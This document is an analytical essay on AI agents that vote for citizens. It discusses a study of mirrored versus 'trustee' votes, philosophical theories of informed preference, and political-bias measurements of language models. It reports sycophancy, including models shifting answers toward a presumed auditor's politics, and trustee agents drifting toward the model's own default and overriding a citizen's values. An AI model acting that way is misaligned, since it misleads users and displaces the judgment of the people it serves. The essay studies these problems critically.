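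On the policies with expert consensus, interest-based votes usually moved towards the experts' position. Agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income profiles. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because the instruction brings votes closer to expert opinion where experts agree, but closer to the model's own position where experts disagree.

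Part of the change among Republicans may be legitimate. A poor Republican and a poor Democrat presumably gain about as much from a pension, so votes based on material interests would depend less on party. In the table, the gap between the parties shrinks from 73 points to 24, which fits this explanation.

Other figures fit less well with the idea that the models weighed each person's finances. If they had, they should have found at least some people who would lose from expensive public programmes. But Claude Haiku and both GPT models voted for universal healthcare and universal pensions essentially every time, for all hundred profiles. Six of those people earn more than $200,000 a year, and some of them would presumably pay more in extra tax than they got back. It looks as if the models treated such programmes as good for people in general and voted the same way for everybody.

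### Voting yes to opposite proposals

The exceptions are mostly on tariffs and genetically modified food. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to keep tariffs low 100% of the time and to raise them 97% of the time. It also voted almost every time both to allow genetically modified food and to ban it. Its average agreement with the experts across all the consensus policies fell from about 80% to 73%. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model is too weak to produce reliable scores, and conclude that this kind of trustee needs a model that can reason fairly well.

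The larger GPT-4o had the same problem to a lesser degree. It voted to keep tariffs low every time, but also voted to raise them 44% of the time. Claude Haiku supported allowing genetically modified food in every case, but also supported banning it in 86% of cases.

The reversed wordings make it possible to check how common this was. A voter who is consistent, and who wants one side or the other of every issue, says yes to exactly half of the twenty contested wordings. The paper's agreement rates for each wording imply these shares of yes votes:

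| Model | Yes votes when mirroring | Yes votes for long-term interest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 49% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 78% |

All four models answered yes about half the time when they predicted a person's vote. Three of them answered yes more often when they scored the person's well-being, and GPT-4o mini answered yes on more than three quarters of the wordings. This may be because a proposal usually mentions something good, such as merit or jobs, which the model attributes to the proposal, while the alternative is just not adopting it. Whatever the cause, whoever drafts the ballot question could decide how such an agent votes.

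Saying yes more often does not account for the main result. The headline figures average both wordings, and a model that said yes to everything would match GPT-4o mini's defaults only 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet did not become more likely to say yes, but its agreement with its default still rose by 15 points. The models also became more opposed to limiting immigration, by 18 points on average. Their support for increasing it rose by more, 33 points, so the wordings in the paper's main table exaggerate the shift when read alone.

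The models' defaults are not always coherent positions either. Claude Sonnet's default answer was no both to raising the minimum wage and to keeping or lowering it. GPT-4o mini's was yes both to using race and gender in hiring to increase diversity and to hiring on merit alone. In such cases, a vote that "moves towards the default" moves towards the model's answer to a single statement rather than towards a coherent political opinion.

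On a few questions, the votes moved away from the default. Claude Sonnet opposed a higher minimum wage by default, but voted for it in 64% of cases when mirroring and 72% as a trustee. The default prompt is about society and the trustee prompt is about one person, so the model may have treated the policy as good for most individuals in the sample but harmful to society. Claude Haiku moved against its default by a larger margin on race and gender in hiring.

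### Following the evidence or following the default

Fulay and colleagues report that every model's default matched the experts on every consensus policy, but the appendix lists one exception, in which Claude said no both to banning genetically modified food and to allowing it on the grounds that it is safe. In every other case the two positions were the same, so an agent that moved towards the default also moved towards the experts.

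The cause of the benefit in the trade-off is therefore unclear. The models may have inferred from the evidence that fluoride is good for Margaret's teeth, or they may have given the same opinion on fluoride that they would have given without any mention of her. An agent that does the latter votes well only on subjects where its training happened to produce the right opinion, and its owner can't tell whether a new local ordinance is one of those subjects.

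The harm in the trade-off is uncertain for a similar reason. If a policy would benefit nearly everyone, a good model should predict a benefit both for society and for Maria, and agreement between the two answers would be a sign of competence. Calling that agreement bias assumes that the model's estimate of her welfare comes from its political leanings. The researchers classed these policies as contested because there is no accepted answer to compare the estimate with.

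A better test would include policies on which a model's default conflicts with the experts. Another would keep the policy the same and change the facts. For example, researchers could tell the agent in half the trials that the congestion charge pays for buses, and in the other half that the money goes into the general budget. If the agent voted the same way in both halves for people who depend on buses, that would suggest it follows its default rather than the evidence.

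Fulay and colleagues gave the models no such facts. "We should increase the minimum wage" does not specify by how much or where, and the pension proposal includes no cost. The model has to fill in these details before it can estimate anyone's well-being, so its general outlook can greatly affect the estimate. The drift towards the default might be smaller if the model were given the full text of a bill, but nobody seems to have measured this.

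The mirrored and interest-based votes also differ in format, not just in aim. The model gives a yes or no directly for the mirrored votes, while for the interest-based votes it gives scores that a formula converts into votes. Asking the model to score how much each person would like each result, and converting those scores in the same way, would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

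### Why these are not informed votes

The goal in the paper's prompts is "overall well-being/benefit to the participant", or in one version "money, relationships, happiness, career". None of the prompts instructs the model to work out what a person would choose if she knew more. Yet the paper describes the trustee's votes on consensus policies as "potentially leading to more informed outcomes", and compares the choice between delegates and trustees to proposals that AI should follow the values people would have if they knew more and had thought longer.

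Margaret might read everything about the pension, agree that it would make her family more secure, and still oppose it because she thinks people should provide for themselves. Her informed vote would then be no and her interest-based vote yes. The experiment doesn't show whether the Republican profiles moved because the trustee corrected their factual errors or because it stopped taking their principles into account. Better information might well change the vote of someone who thinks fluoride is poisonous, but its effect on a vote about abortion is much less clear.

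A focus on personal benefit is also a poor fit for citizens who vote for the good of others, as Marta would if she knew about the bus fund. A trustee that followed the prompts would vote no for her, and giving more weight to the long term would not change that if she kept driving for the next thirty years. The prompts could count her concern for others as part of her happiness, but then the model would have to decide how much of that concern is a benefit to her and how much is a sacrifice she is willing to make.

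Five of the six prompts ask what happens if the proposal passes or fails, but the other asks how the person would benefit "if you vote YES versus NO". A single vote almost never decides a referendum, so a model that took that prompt literally would give both votes nearly the same score.

The researchers would need a new prompt to test informed votes with the same hundred biographies. It would give the model the relevant facts and ask how each person would vote, by her own standards, after learning them. The researchers could then compare these votes with the mirrored and trustee votes. If the informed votes of Republican profiles stayed close to the mirrored ones on contested policies but moved towards the experts' positions on fluoride and vaccines, that would be a reason to prefer the informed-vote instruction to the trustee instruction.

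Even that would not show how accurate the votes were, because the voters are invented, a limitation Fulay and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can ask Margaret whether she would have opposed the pension, or follow her for thirty years to see whether it made her better off. The mirrored votes may also be too partisan, since one language model wrote a biography of a "staunch Republican" and the models then predicted how such a character would vote. If real Republicans are more divided than the invented ones, the rise from 19% to 62% overstates how many votes a trustee would change.

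### The link to sycophancy

Fulay and colleagues connect sycophancy with the delegate design. They describe sycophancy as giving too much weight to a user's immediate preferences, such as a wish for affirmation, and too little to her longer-term interest in the truth or her own welfare. On this view, a sycophantic chatbot and an agent that mirrors Marta's mistake about the bus fund have the same fault. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues more broadly that developers who train models on ratings and other signs of immediate satisfaction neglect what is good for people in the long run.

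The comparison with sycophantic chatbots is useful but limited. A sycophantic chatbot gives its user false or one-sided information. An agent can cast the vote Marta asked for without telling her anything false, and it can also tell her where the money goes. That would remove the sycophancy without making the agent a trustee. The experiment also does not measure sycophancy directly, because the models never talk with a user they could flatter.

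Sycophancy does matter for how people would choose between the two kinds of agent. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on an experiment that followed users over time. Letting people choose between neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems did not reduce their preference for sycophancy. If the same is true of voting agents, a company that offers Marta several settings should not expect her to pick the one that contradicts her. However, those systems gave personal guidance, and people may want something different from software that votes for them.

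The models may also have been tailoring their answers to the researchers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, political questions with and without a sentence about who was asking. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time when the prompt did not identify the asker. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Asked to describe the unidentified asker, the models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted, they chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time on average.

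So a model's default answers depend partly on who seems to be asking. If the trustee prompts, with their scores and time periods, also look like a researcher's questions, some of the drift that Fulay and colleagues found may be sycophancy towards a presumed academic. A real agent would be talking to Marta, and its default might change with her politics. Törnberg and Schimmel did not test trustee prompts, so this is only a possibility, but it could easily be tested by adding a sentence about the asker to each of the six prompts. If the interest-based votes changed with the asker while the biography stayed the same, they would not be reliable estimates of what is good for the person described.

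### Newer models and real voters

The four models belong to an earlier generation, and there appears to be no published replication on newer ones. Fulay and colleagues found that each company's larger model drifted further towards its default on contested policies than the smaller one (15 points compared with 13 for the Claude models, and 20 compared with about 10 for the GPT models). They suggest that larger models may be better at representing different people but may also have stronger biases. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides size. More capable models would probably stop voting for both high and low tariffs. It is harder to guess whether they would also stop drifting towards their defaults, and the direction may depend on the company, since *PoliticsBench* (2026) found a leftward lean in seven of eight models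 but not in Grok.

A replication would be cheap, since the original cost about $500 in fees to model providers. It would be more informative with real people, who could say how they would vote, read the trustee's reasons and decide whether they accepted them. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) uses part of this procedure for decisions about household energy. Participants help to write a description of their agent and say how well it represents them. They later answer a survey, and the researcher compares their answers with the agent's. According to the study's full title, participation "may drive overtrust", so a citizen's approval of her trustee would not be enough to show that it served her well.

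*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), the closest recent study with real respondents, compares a language model's advice on which party to support with how the respondents voted. For just over half of them, the recommended party would have been a better overall match for their views on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change than the party they chose. The improvement was much larger among people with little formal education or interest in politics. The model's advice is closer to an informed vote than anything in the trustee experiment, because the model works from the respondent's own positions and corrects, at most, her knowledge of the parties.

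The model agreed with a simple calculation based on experts' ratings of the parties for just under 70% of voters. The study mentions that the two could differ if, for example, the model rated Germany's Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. It would then assign more opponents of immigration to the far-right AfD. An agent could thus respect a citizen's values completely and still cast the wrong vote for her because it had wrong information about the parties.

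## What "informed" means and whether the informed vote is still the citizen's

Before working out how Marta would vote, an agent could correct her one mistake about the congestion charge. It could also supply every relevant fact, make her a more careful reasoner or let her reconsider what she cares about. Philosophers have used "informed preference" for the result of any of these changes. But most of them wanted to define what is good for a person or what she has reason to do, so they seldom had to ask whether anybody could use her informed preference to vote in her name.

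### Versions of the improved self

According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the leading theories are "full information accounts", which hold that what is good for a person is determined by what she would prefer if she had accurate information about the world and about what each option would be like. Someone who has no wish to eat pineapple might love it once he tasted it, so his lack of interest doesn't show that pineapple would do him no good. The theories differ in what else they change about the person.

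The economist John Harsanyi proposed a relatively modest correction to people's preferences. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This definition does not require them to acquire new goals. When he added up preferences to decide what society should do, however, he left out antisocial ones such as envy and sadism, which people may keep however much they know.

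Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), allowed information to change the desires themselves. In his test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, and a desire is rational if it survives. Nobody may praise her, scold her or use value-laden language during the process, so that only facts and logic influence her desires. A desire too deeply rooted for any fact to change counts as rational, even if she acquired it by accident in childhood.

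Peter Railton added a second step in the 1980s. He asked what a person with full information and no errors of reasoning would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. If he understood his condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. The thought experiment changes Lonnie's knowledge and reasoning but keeps his body, circumstances and actual limits fixed.

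That second step can reverse a vote. Suppose the congestion charge came with a rebate for commuters who filed a form every month. A fully informed Marta would file the form, and might vote yes for herself. But she would also know that the actual Marta loses forms, so she might want a no vote for her. An agent told to vote as Marta would if informed could therefore vote differently from one told to vote as her informed self would advise.

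Michael Smith also asks for advice from the improved self, but he idealizes that self further. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which includes having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and making her desires coherent and unified. Smith expects that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things for anyone in the same circumstances. This idealization keeps a person's circumstances fixed but may change her values. If he is right, an agent that followed his account far enough could stop asking what its owner cares about, because it would reach the same answer for her opponents.

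In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for an extremely advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, describes an AI that would do what people alive today would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control or more ability to change themselves. The extrapolation starts with existing people, but very little about them has to stay the same. As a safeguard, the AI acts only to the extent that most of these extrapolated people would want the same thing. Nearly all of them might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but they may not agree about a congestion charge. A voting agent that extrapolated Marta alone would make the same radical changes without requiring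 this agreement.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, suggested in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) how developers could approach this ideal with language models. He was concerned with questions on which a system needs one policy for everybody, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion. Developers would collect such questions, pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about them with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the discussions. Each participant would also write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. A model would learn to imitate participants given these descriptions, and copies of it with different descriptions would deliberate about new questions. A final step would combine their conclusions into an answer.

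Leike wanted a cheap approximation of human panels for the millions of small questions they could not discuss, since each panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. He did not want to replace people in important decisions. But he imagined that anyone could describe themselves and run a simulated panel as if they had taken part, which is close to a personal voting agent that deliberates before it votes.

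His simulated citizens get more information and more discussion, but he wanted them to keep the values of people today. If humanity changed its mind about a moral question, developers would have to record new deliberations. He accepted that moral progress would then go no faster than people do. He also acknowledged that he had not worked out how to make a simulated person cleverer without changing her values, since people tend to change their values as they become better educated and think more critically.

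### Whether informed preferences are the real ones

Unlike the theories of well-being and reasons, Ahlstrom-Vij's account holds that what a person would prefer if informed is what she really prefers now. In his example, someone has to choose between two economic policies that are identical except that one greatly reduces immigration. She chooses that one because she believes it will help the economy. Then she learns that immigration tends to help the economy, and would choose the other policy if asked again. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that she never preferred the policy she chose, rejecting the common view in economics that a person's choices reveal her preferences. The political theorist Robert Goodin similarly argued in 1995 that choices made in ignorance give a misleading indication of what people prefer, and that serving their "real" preferences requires disregarding that indication.

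A critic could say that her preference simply changed from the first policy to the second when she learned more. Ahlstrom-Vij replies with what he calls the argument from regret. If the critic were right, she would see her earlier choice as support for a bad policy and feel about it much as she would about a stranger's. But her own choice troubles her more, and if asked "Was that really what you wanted?", she would say no. He thinks the best explanation is that she let herself down by acting against what she wanted all along.

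The difference in feeling is real, but a simpler explanation is that she made one choice and the stranger made the other. A man who voted for segregation because he believed in it might later find it abhorrent. His old vote may then trouble him far more than his neighbour's identical vote, yet nobody would say that he had secretly preferred integration. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels worse than any bystander does, though he had no mistaken preference either. People feel a special kind of regret about what they themselves have done, whether or not it went against their preferences at the time.

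The argument also assumes that a vote expresses a preference. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that some theorists think votes express beliefs, for example about what is just or what serves the common good. He answers that researchers could survey people's beliefs instead and model the informed ones, or convert the beliefs back into preferences. That procedure would work, but it makes the claim about what is "real" harder to defend. Marta would drop her belief about the general budget if she read the ordinance, but it would be strange to say that she had really believed all along that the money went to buses.

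The argument from regret is convincing in a narrower set of cases, where information corrects the means to something a person already wants. It is weak where information changes what she wants. The person in the immigration example wanted a stronger economy before she learned the facts and still wants one afterwards. She can say that the policy she chose worked against this aim without deciding which policy she "really" preferred. The segregationist has no such aim to appeal to, because the aim itself changed. Ahlstrom-Vij describes the informed citizen as otherwise "just the way you are", but his preferred model also lets authoritarian attitudes vary with knowledge, so more than the citizen's knowledge can change.

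An agent can also test the claim without waiting for regret. It can ask Marta today, before she reads anything, how she would want to vote if the charge did pay for buses. If she says she would vote yes, she already has the preference the agent will act on, and the agent only has to find out whether the charge pays for buses. She could be wrong about how she would feel. But an informed vote that follows from her conditional answer expresses a current preference in the ordinary sense, and it makes little difference whether her unconditional preference changed.

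### Whether one person could know enough

On most of these theories, a fully informed person must appreciate what it would be like to live with each option, as well as know what an ordinance says. Several philosophers doubt that anyone could. Sobel recalls that he, Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb all published versions of this objection between 1988 and 1995. His own example is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would have to experience each one as someone who had never been kissed, which is impossible after the first.

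Rosati argued that how an experience strikes someone depends on her character and history, not only on what she remembers. The traits that let her appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another, so she would need incompatible personalities to see every possible life from the inside. Erasing her memory after each experience would solve the problem with the first kiss, but someone must eventually compare the experiences, and that person's own character may keep her from appreciating some of them.

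The objection matters little for the informed vote on the congestion charge, because Marta can read the clause about revenue without losing the ability to appreciate anything else. It is more serious for a referendum on assisted dying. A fully informed voter might have to know what it is like to be in unbearable pain with no legal way to end it, and also what it is like to be disabled and suspect that relatives would find one's death convenient. Each experience could change how she perceived the other. An agent can give her testimony from both kinds of people, but testimony falls far short of the full acquaintance that the theories require. Sobel helped to develop this objection, but in 2009 he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being.

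Velleman's objection applies even to plain facts. In his 1988 discussion of Brandt, he pointed out that the same fact can be presented in many forms, such as a sentence, a picture or a comparison, and that these may affect a person's desires differently. Telling her to consider the facts vividly doesn't settle which form she should use. If the congestion charge is $5 a day and Marta drives to work on 220 days a year, she pays $1,100 a year. She might accept the charge when she compares $5 to the price of a sandwich, but reject it when she compares $1,100 to the price of a holiday. Her informed preference would then depend on which comparison she used, even though she knew the same facts either way.

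A designer could reply by counting a preference as informed only if it stays the same under every accurate presentation of the facts. If Marta's agent predicts that she would vote yes whether she saw the daily or the annual figure, Velleman's problem doesn't arise for that vote. If her predicted vote depends on the figure, she has no single informed preference for the agent to follow, and the facts won't produce one. The test is sensible, but it will leave some votes undetermined.

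### Why improve the person at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles these theories to prefer improved desires to actual ones. Sobel recounts Enoch's analogy with a watch. It makes sense to change the battery before checking the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would serve no purpose. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there should be no reason to improve them first. If there is a reason, the desires seem to be only a way of detecting what is good independently of them.

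Enoch aims his dilemma at theories of value, but it also applies to an agent that claims to speak for a citizen. Suppose a designer gives the simulated Marta more facts, more patience and a better grasp of economics because this makes her more likely to reach the right decision on the congestion charge. The vote's authority then comes from the decision being right, and Marta is an instrument for finding it. The designer could replace her with a better instrument, such as an economist. If the designer says instead that the vote has authority because it is Marta's, it is unclear why her actual view is not good enough.

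Sobel answers that the improvement has a purpose even if there is no independent truth about what a person should want. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster is equally hungry each time, cleans her palate between flavours and tries them in varying order, so that she responds to what each one really tastes like. Nobody has to know which flavour ought to win, and the test can even be double-blind. Similarly, a person with a false picture of an option wants the option as she imagines it, and she can respond to the real option only if her picture is accurate.

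This fits Marta's mistake well. She opposes a charge whose revenue disappears into the general budget, but that charge is not on the ballot. A mirrored vote applies her opinion of that imaginary charge to the real one. Sobel says that she does, in a sense, have a desire about the real option, since people can want or reject things they misunderstand. But an informed desire is more truly about its object, and this gives the agent a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on whether congestion charges are a good idea.

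Enoch allowed from the start that a theory might escape his objection if it openly revised the ordinary understanding of value instead of claiming to describe it. He rejected the rest of the defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The dispute about value may not be resolvable, but Sobel's reply gives a designer a useful limit. He says that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it doesn't help the person forecast more accurately what the options would be like. Reading the ordinance improves Marta's forecast of the charge, while making her more generous or fonder of cycling would not, even if it made her a better person.

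### When reasonable procedures disagree

Designers who agree that they should improve Marta's understanding still have to choose how, and Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there may be no privileged procedure. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. An ideal self that has read everything would regard egoism as an insight, while one that avoids corrupting books would remain an altruist and regard the novel as brainwashing. More information doesn't settle which is right, because they disagree about whether the novel should change his values.

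The same thing can happen with less dramatic material. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Marta's agent has corrected her mistake about the revenue, so *p* is 0.95, *B* is 6 and *C* is 4. It then simulates her listening to two true accounts. One, from a care worker who has to drive to night shifts and can barely afford the charge, raises *C*. The other, from a man who missed hospital appointments because his bus didn't run, raises *B*. Assume that the first account Marta hears moves her by three points and the second, which she hears after she has begun to take a side, by only one.

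| Procedure | *B* | *C* | Score | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the error and keep her weights fixed | 6 | 4 | +1.70 | Yes |
| Care worker first, then patient | 7 | 7 | −0.35 | No |
| Patient first, then care worker | 9 | 5 | +3.55 | Yes |

In the last two rows, Marta hears the same words in different orders, neither of which is misleading. She votes no if a care worker speaks first and yes in the other order. She also votes yes if her weights are not allowed to change. A designer who thought that informed people should keep their values would therefore cast the opposite vote for her from one who let a care worker speak first.

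Averaging the two orders doesn't clearly help. Their mean score is +1.60, which is a yes, but counting the votes gives a tie, and the size of the scores depends on an arbitrary scale. Presenting both accounts side by side would be another procedure with its own effect.

The agent could leave the choice to Marta, but Carlsmith sees difficulties with this too. She may have no opinion, or conflicting opinions, about the order in which to hear from strangers. If she has a firm opinion, it could be a mistake that she would correct on reflection. Appealing to her improved self is circular, because the agent needs a procedure to produce that self. The improved self's approval of that procedure doesn't help either, since a brainwashed person may also be grateful for the brainwashing. The Marta who heard the care worker first could well think it right to begin with the people who lose out, and the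 other Marta could think the same about those who benefit.

One of the two replies Carlsmith considers is to hope that the procedures will agree if they all go on long enough. Perhaps the effect of the order would fade by the hundredth account, in which case the two Martas above are just poorly informed. But people's values depend a good deal on whom they happened to meet and what they read first, and nobody has shown that longer reflection removes the effects of such accidents.

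The other reply is to tolerate some disagreement between procedures. Hardly any reasonable procedure would leave him wanting to spend his life eating bricks, so the procedures can correct some of the same mistakes even if their results differ on much else. This reply suits ballots better. If correcting Marta's error leads to a yes under a dozen different orders, presentations and simulated panels, it matters little that philosophers can't identify the ideal one. Leike similarly suggested rerunning each simulated deliberation with different participants to see how much the result varied. If it does vary, the vote depends on the choice of procedure as much as on Marta.

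Carlsmith concludes that a person's hypothetical selves can advise her but have no authority over her unless she grants it. When a friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. But if an agent has already voted as a citizen's ideal self would, the citizen has no chance to respond.

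### From correcting a fact to revising values

The agent is most justified in claiming to speak for Marta when it corrects a factual error, because it keeps all her aims and replaces only her false belief about where the money goes. She can read the clause in the ordinance and answer again, which would also show whether she said no because of that belief.

Adding information is a weaker basis than correcting a mistake, because she may not have made one. Suppose a similar charge in another city reduced traffic noticeably but hurt small shops for a year or two. Marta had no belief about either effect and has never said how much she cares about shopkeepers. Sobel's justification still applies, since both facts give her a truer picture of the option. But someone has to choose which of the countless true facts about a congestion charge are relevant, so an accurate briefing could still be slanted.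 The agent also has to predict how she would react to facts she has not seen, and language models have so far been poor at predicting individuals' reactions. The resulting vote is hers only if both the selection and the prediction are sound.

Improving her reasoning can mean correcting a mistake or resolving a conflict between her views. If Marta multiplies $5 by 220 and gets $11,000, she will accept the correction as soon as she sees it, and the agent's claim is about as strong as with any other factual error. The claim is much weaker if her views conflict. Suppose she supported higher parking fees to pay for buses last year, but opposes the congestion charge because she thinks nobody should have to pay to use a public street. When the agent points out that parked cars use the street too, she can't explain the difference. To be consistent, she has to give up either her support for the parking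 fees or her objection to the charge. If the agent chooses for her, it makes a judgment that she never made. Carlsmith also asks why consistency should be able to eliminate a value altogether, when it could be just one of the things a person cares about.

When the agent revises Marta's values, it has little claim to be casting her vote. Suppose it predicts that after long reflection she would care more about night-shift workers and vote no. Marta doesn't have that reason today, isn't mistaken to lack it, and might reject it if someone proposed it. None of her conditional answers about buses commit her to it. The agent would be voting on behalf of a person she could become, and the two orders of testimony show that she could become more than one such person.

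The informed vote has a somewhat stronger claim to be Marta's if it reflects a change she already wants. She might admit that part of her hostility to the charge is irritation with cyclists, and wish she could get over it. An agent that left the irritation out would then be following her wish. But Carlsmith points out that the wish to be rid of a desire is also a desire, and it is not obvious why it should always take priority. Marta would have to say that she wanted it to take priority in this vote. Otherwise, the agent could work with the values she has and adopt new ones only after she has changed her mind herself, as Leike proposed doing for society.

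## Who decides what counts as informed

Before an agent can work out how Marta would vote if she were informed, somebody has to make several choices. They have to choose which facts to include. A briefing on the congestion charge could cover bus revenue, air quality, shop takings or the price of the cameras, and some of these help one side. They have to choose which experts' forecasts the agent will accept. They need a test of knowledge if the agent compares Marta with better-informed people or has to judge whether she already knows enough. They also have to decide what stays the same about her, which can matter as much as the facts. In Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum model, changing only the control variables more than doubled the estimated effect of information.

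They also have to decide what the agent does when experts disagree. Suppose some researchers expect the bus fund to double the service, which leaves *B*, the value of better buses to Marta, at 6. Others expect the bus companies to absorb half the money, which lowers *B* to 3. With *p* at 0.95 and *C* at 4, her score is +1.70 if the optimists are right and −1.15 if the pessimists are. An agent that weights the two camps equally uses a *B* of 4.5 and votes yes. If it gives the pessimists twice the weight because they have published twice as many papers, *B* is 4 and it votes no. Marta has never thought about how to weight transport researchers, so whoever chooses the weights determines her vote.

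### The people behind each choice

Who makes these choices depends on who runs the agent. The table gives the most likely answers.

| Who runs it | Facts and experts | Knowledge test | What stays fixed about Marta | When experts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Staff who choose training data and write the model's instructions | Staff, if there is a test | Product designers | Often nobody explicitly, so the model's training decides |
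| Public body | Officials, under elected politicians | Election or statistics officials | Officials, perhaps under a law | An official panel |
| Party | Policy staff | Party staff | Party staff, who would probably keep her party loyalty fixed | The party leadership |
| Civic group | Its researchers, perhaps under pressure from funders | A committee | The same committee | The committee, or it reports both views |
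| Marta | Marta, by picking sources | Marta, if she wants one | Marta, by listing what the agent may not change | Marta, or an expert she trusts |

A party's agent would be the most openly biased, but Marta would know which way it leaned. An official agent has a less obvious problem, because the council that proposed the charge would also control the briefing on it.

The rows also overlap, because a party, a council or a civic group would probably rent its language model from an AI company, which has already made some of these choices in training. Even if Marta picks every source herself, she relies on the model to summarise them fairly. The model's political leaning therefore matters whoever runs the agent.

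### Measuring the leaning

Most independent tests find that current models lean left. The test closest to a voting agent's task is *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), which compares models' predicted votes with the recorded votes of real parties. It also places models and parties on one map, using a survey in which political scientists rate European parties. The models were on the left or in the centre and showed a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

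Other researchers ask people whether they perceive a slant. *PoliticsBench* cites a 2025 study by Westwood and colleagues, in which respondents saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of 24 models. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes what appears to be the same study, and reports that a small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. But perceived slant is a poor guide to accuracy. If Marta believes the money goes into the general budget, a correct sentence about the bus fund may look to her like propaganda for the charge.

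A model's measured political position also depends on how it is tested. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight openly available models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers sampled 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other features, across 14 languages. Most models were left-wing and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format changed the results considerably.

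The researchers also told the models to answer as people with particular politics. Most models' answers did not become more authoritarian when they were given the authoritarian left-wing persona. An agent built on such a model might misrepresent a citizen who wants both higher taxes on the rich and harsher criminal sentences, even if it represents libertarians well.

Developers' own tests usually measure something different. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes sending six models thousands of paired prompts on hundreds of political stances. In the example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks for the opposing case. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the score reflects how well a model engages with opposing perspectives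 and how often it refuses to answer.

Fortune (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's test, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own model, which makes the test more credible, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so the company also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the prompt asked.

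According to the summary that Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) found that the company's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The biased responses presented opinions as the model's own, covered one side better than the other or used language that agitated the user further. OpenAI reports 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

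The independent results and the developers' results can both be right, because a model can write equally good essays for and against the congestion charge and still vote yes when it has to choose. Marta's agent uses the ability to argue both sides when it briefs her. The model's own leaning influences the agent when it has to fill a gap in her views, or when it is told to serve her long-term interest, as Fulay and colleagues found.

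None of these tests checks whether an agent corrects mistakes evenly. A designer could test this by giving the agent invented citizens, half with false beliefs that favour the charge and half with false beliefs that count against it. If the agent corrected 90% of the errors that lead to a no and only 60% of those that lead to a yes, it would push the result towards yes, even if everything it told people was true.

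### Neutrality as a contract term

The United States government has made neutrality a condition for the language models it buys. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

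The order covers federal purchases, so it would not apply to an agent that Marta bought herself or one that her city provided. FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan* reports that, under the order's text, the government should be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. The order may still affect both agents, because companies sell similar models to everyone. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics told FedScoop that federal purchasing can put significant pressure on product design, especially at smaller firms.

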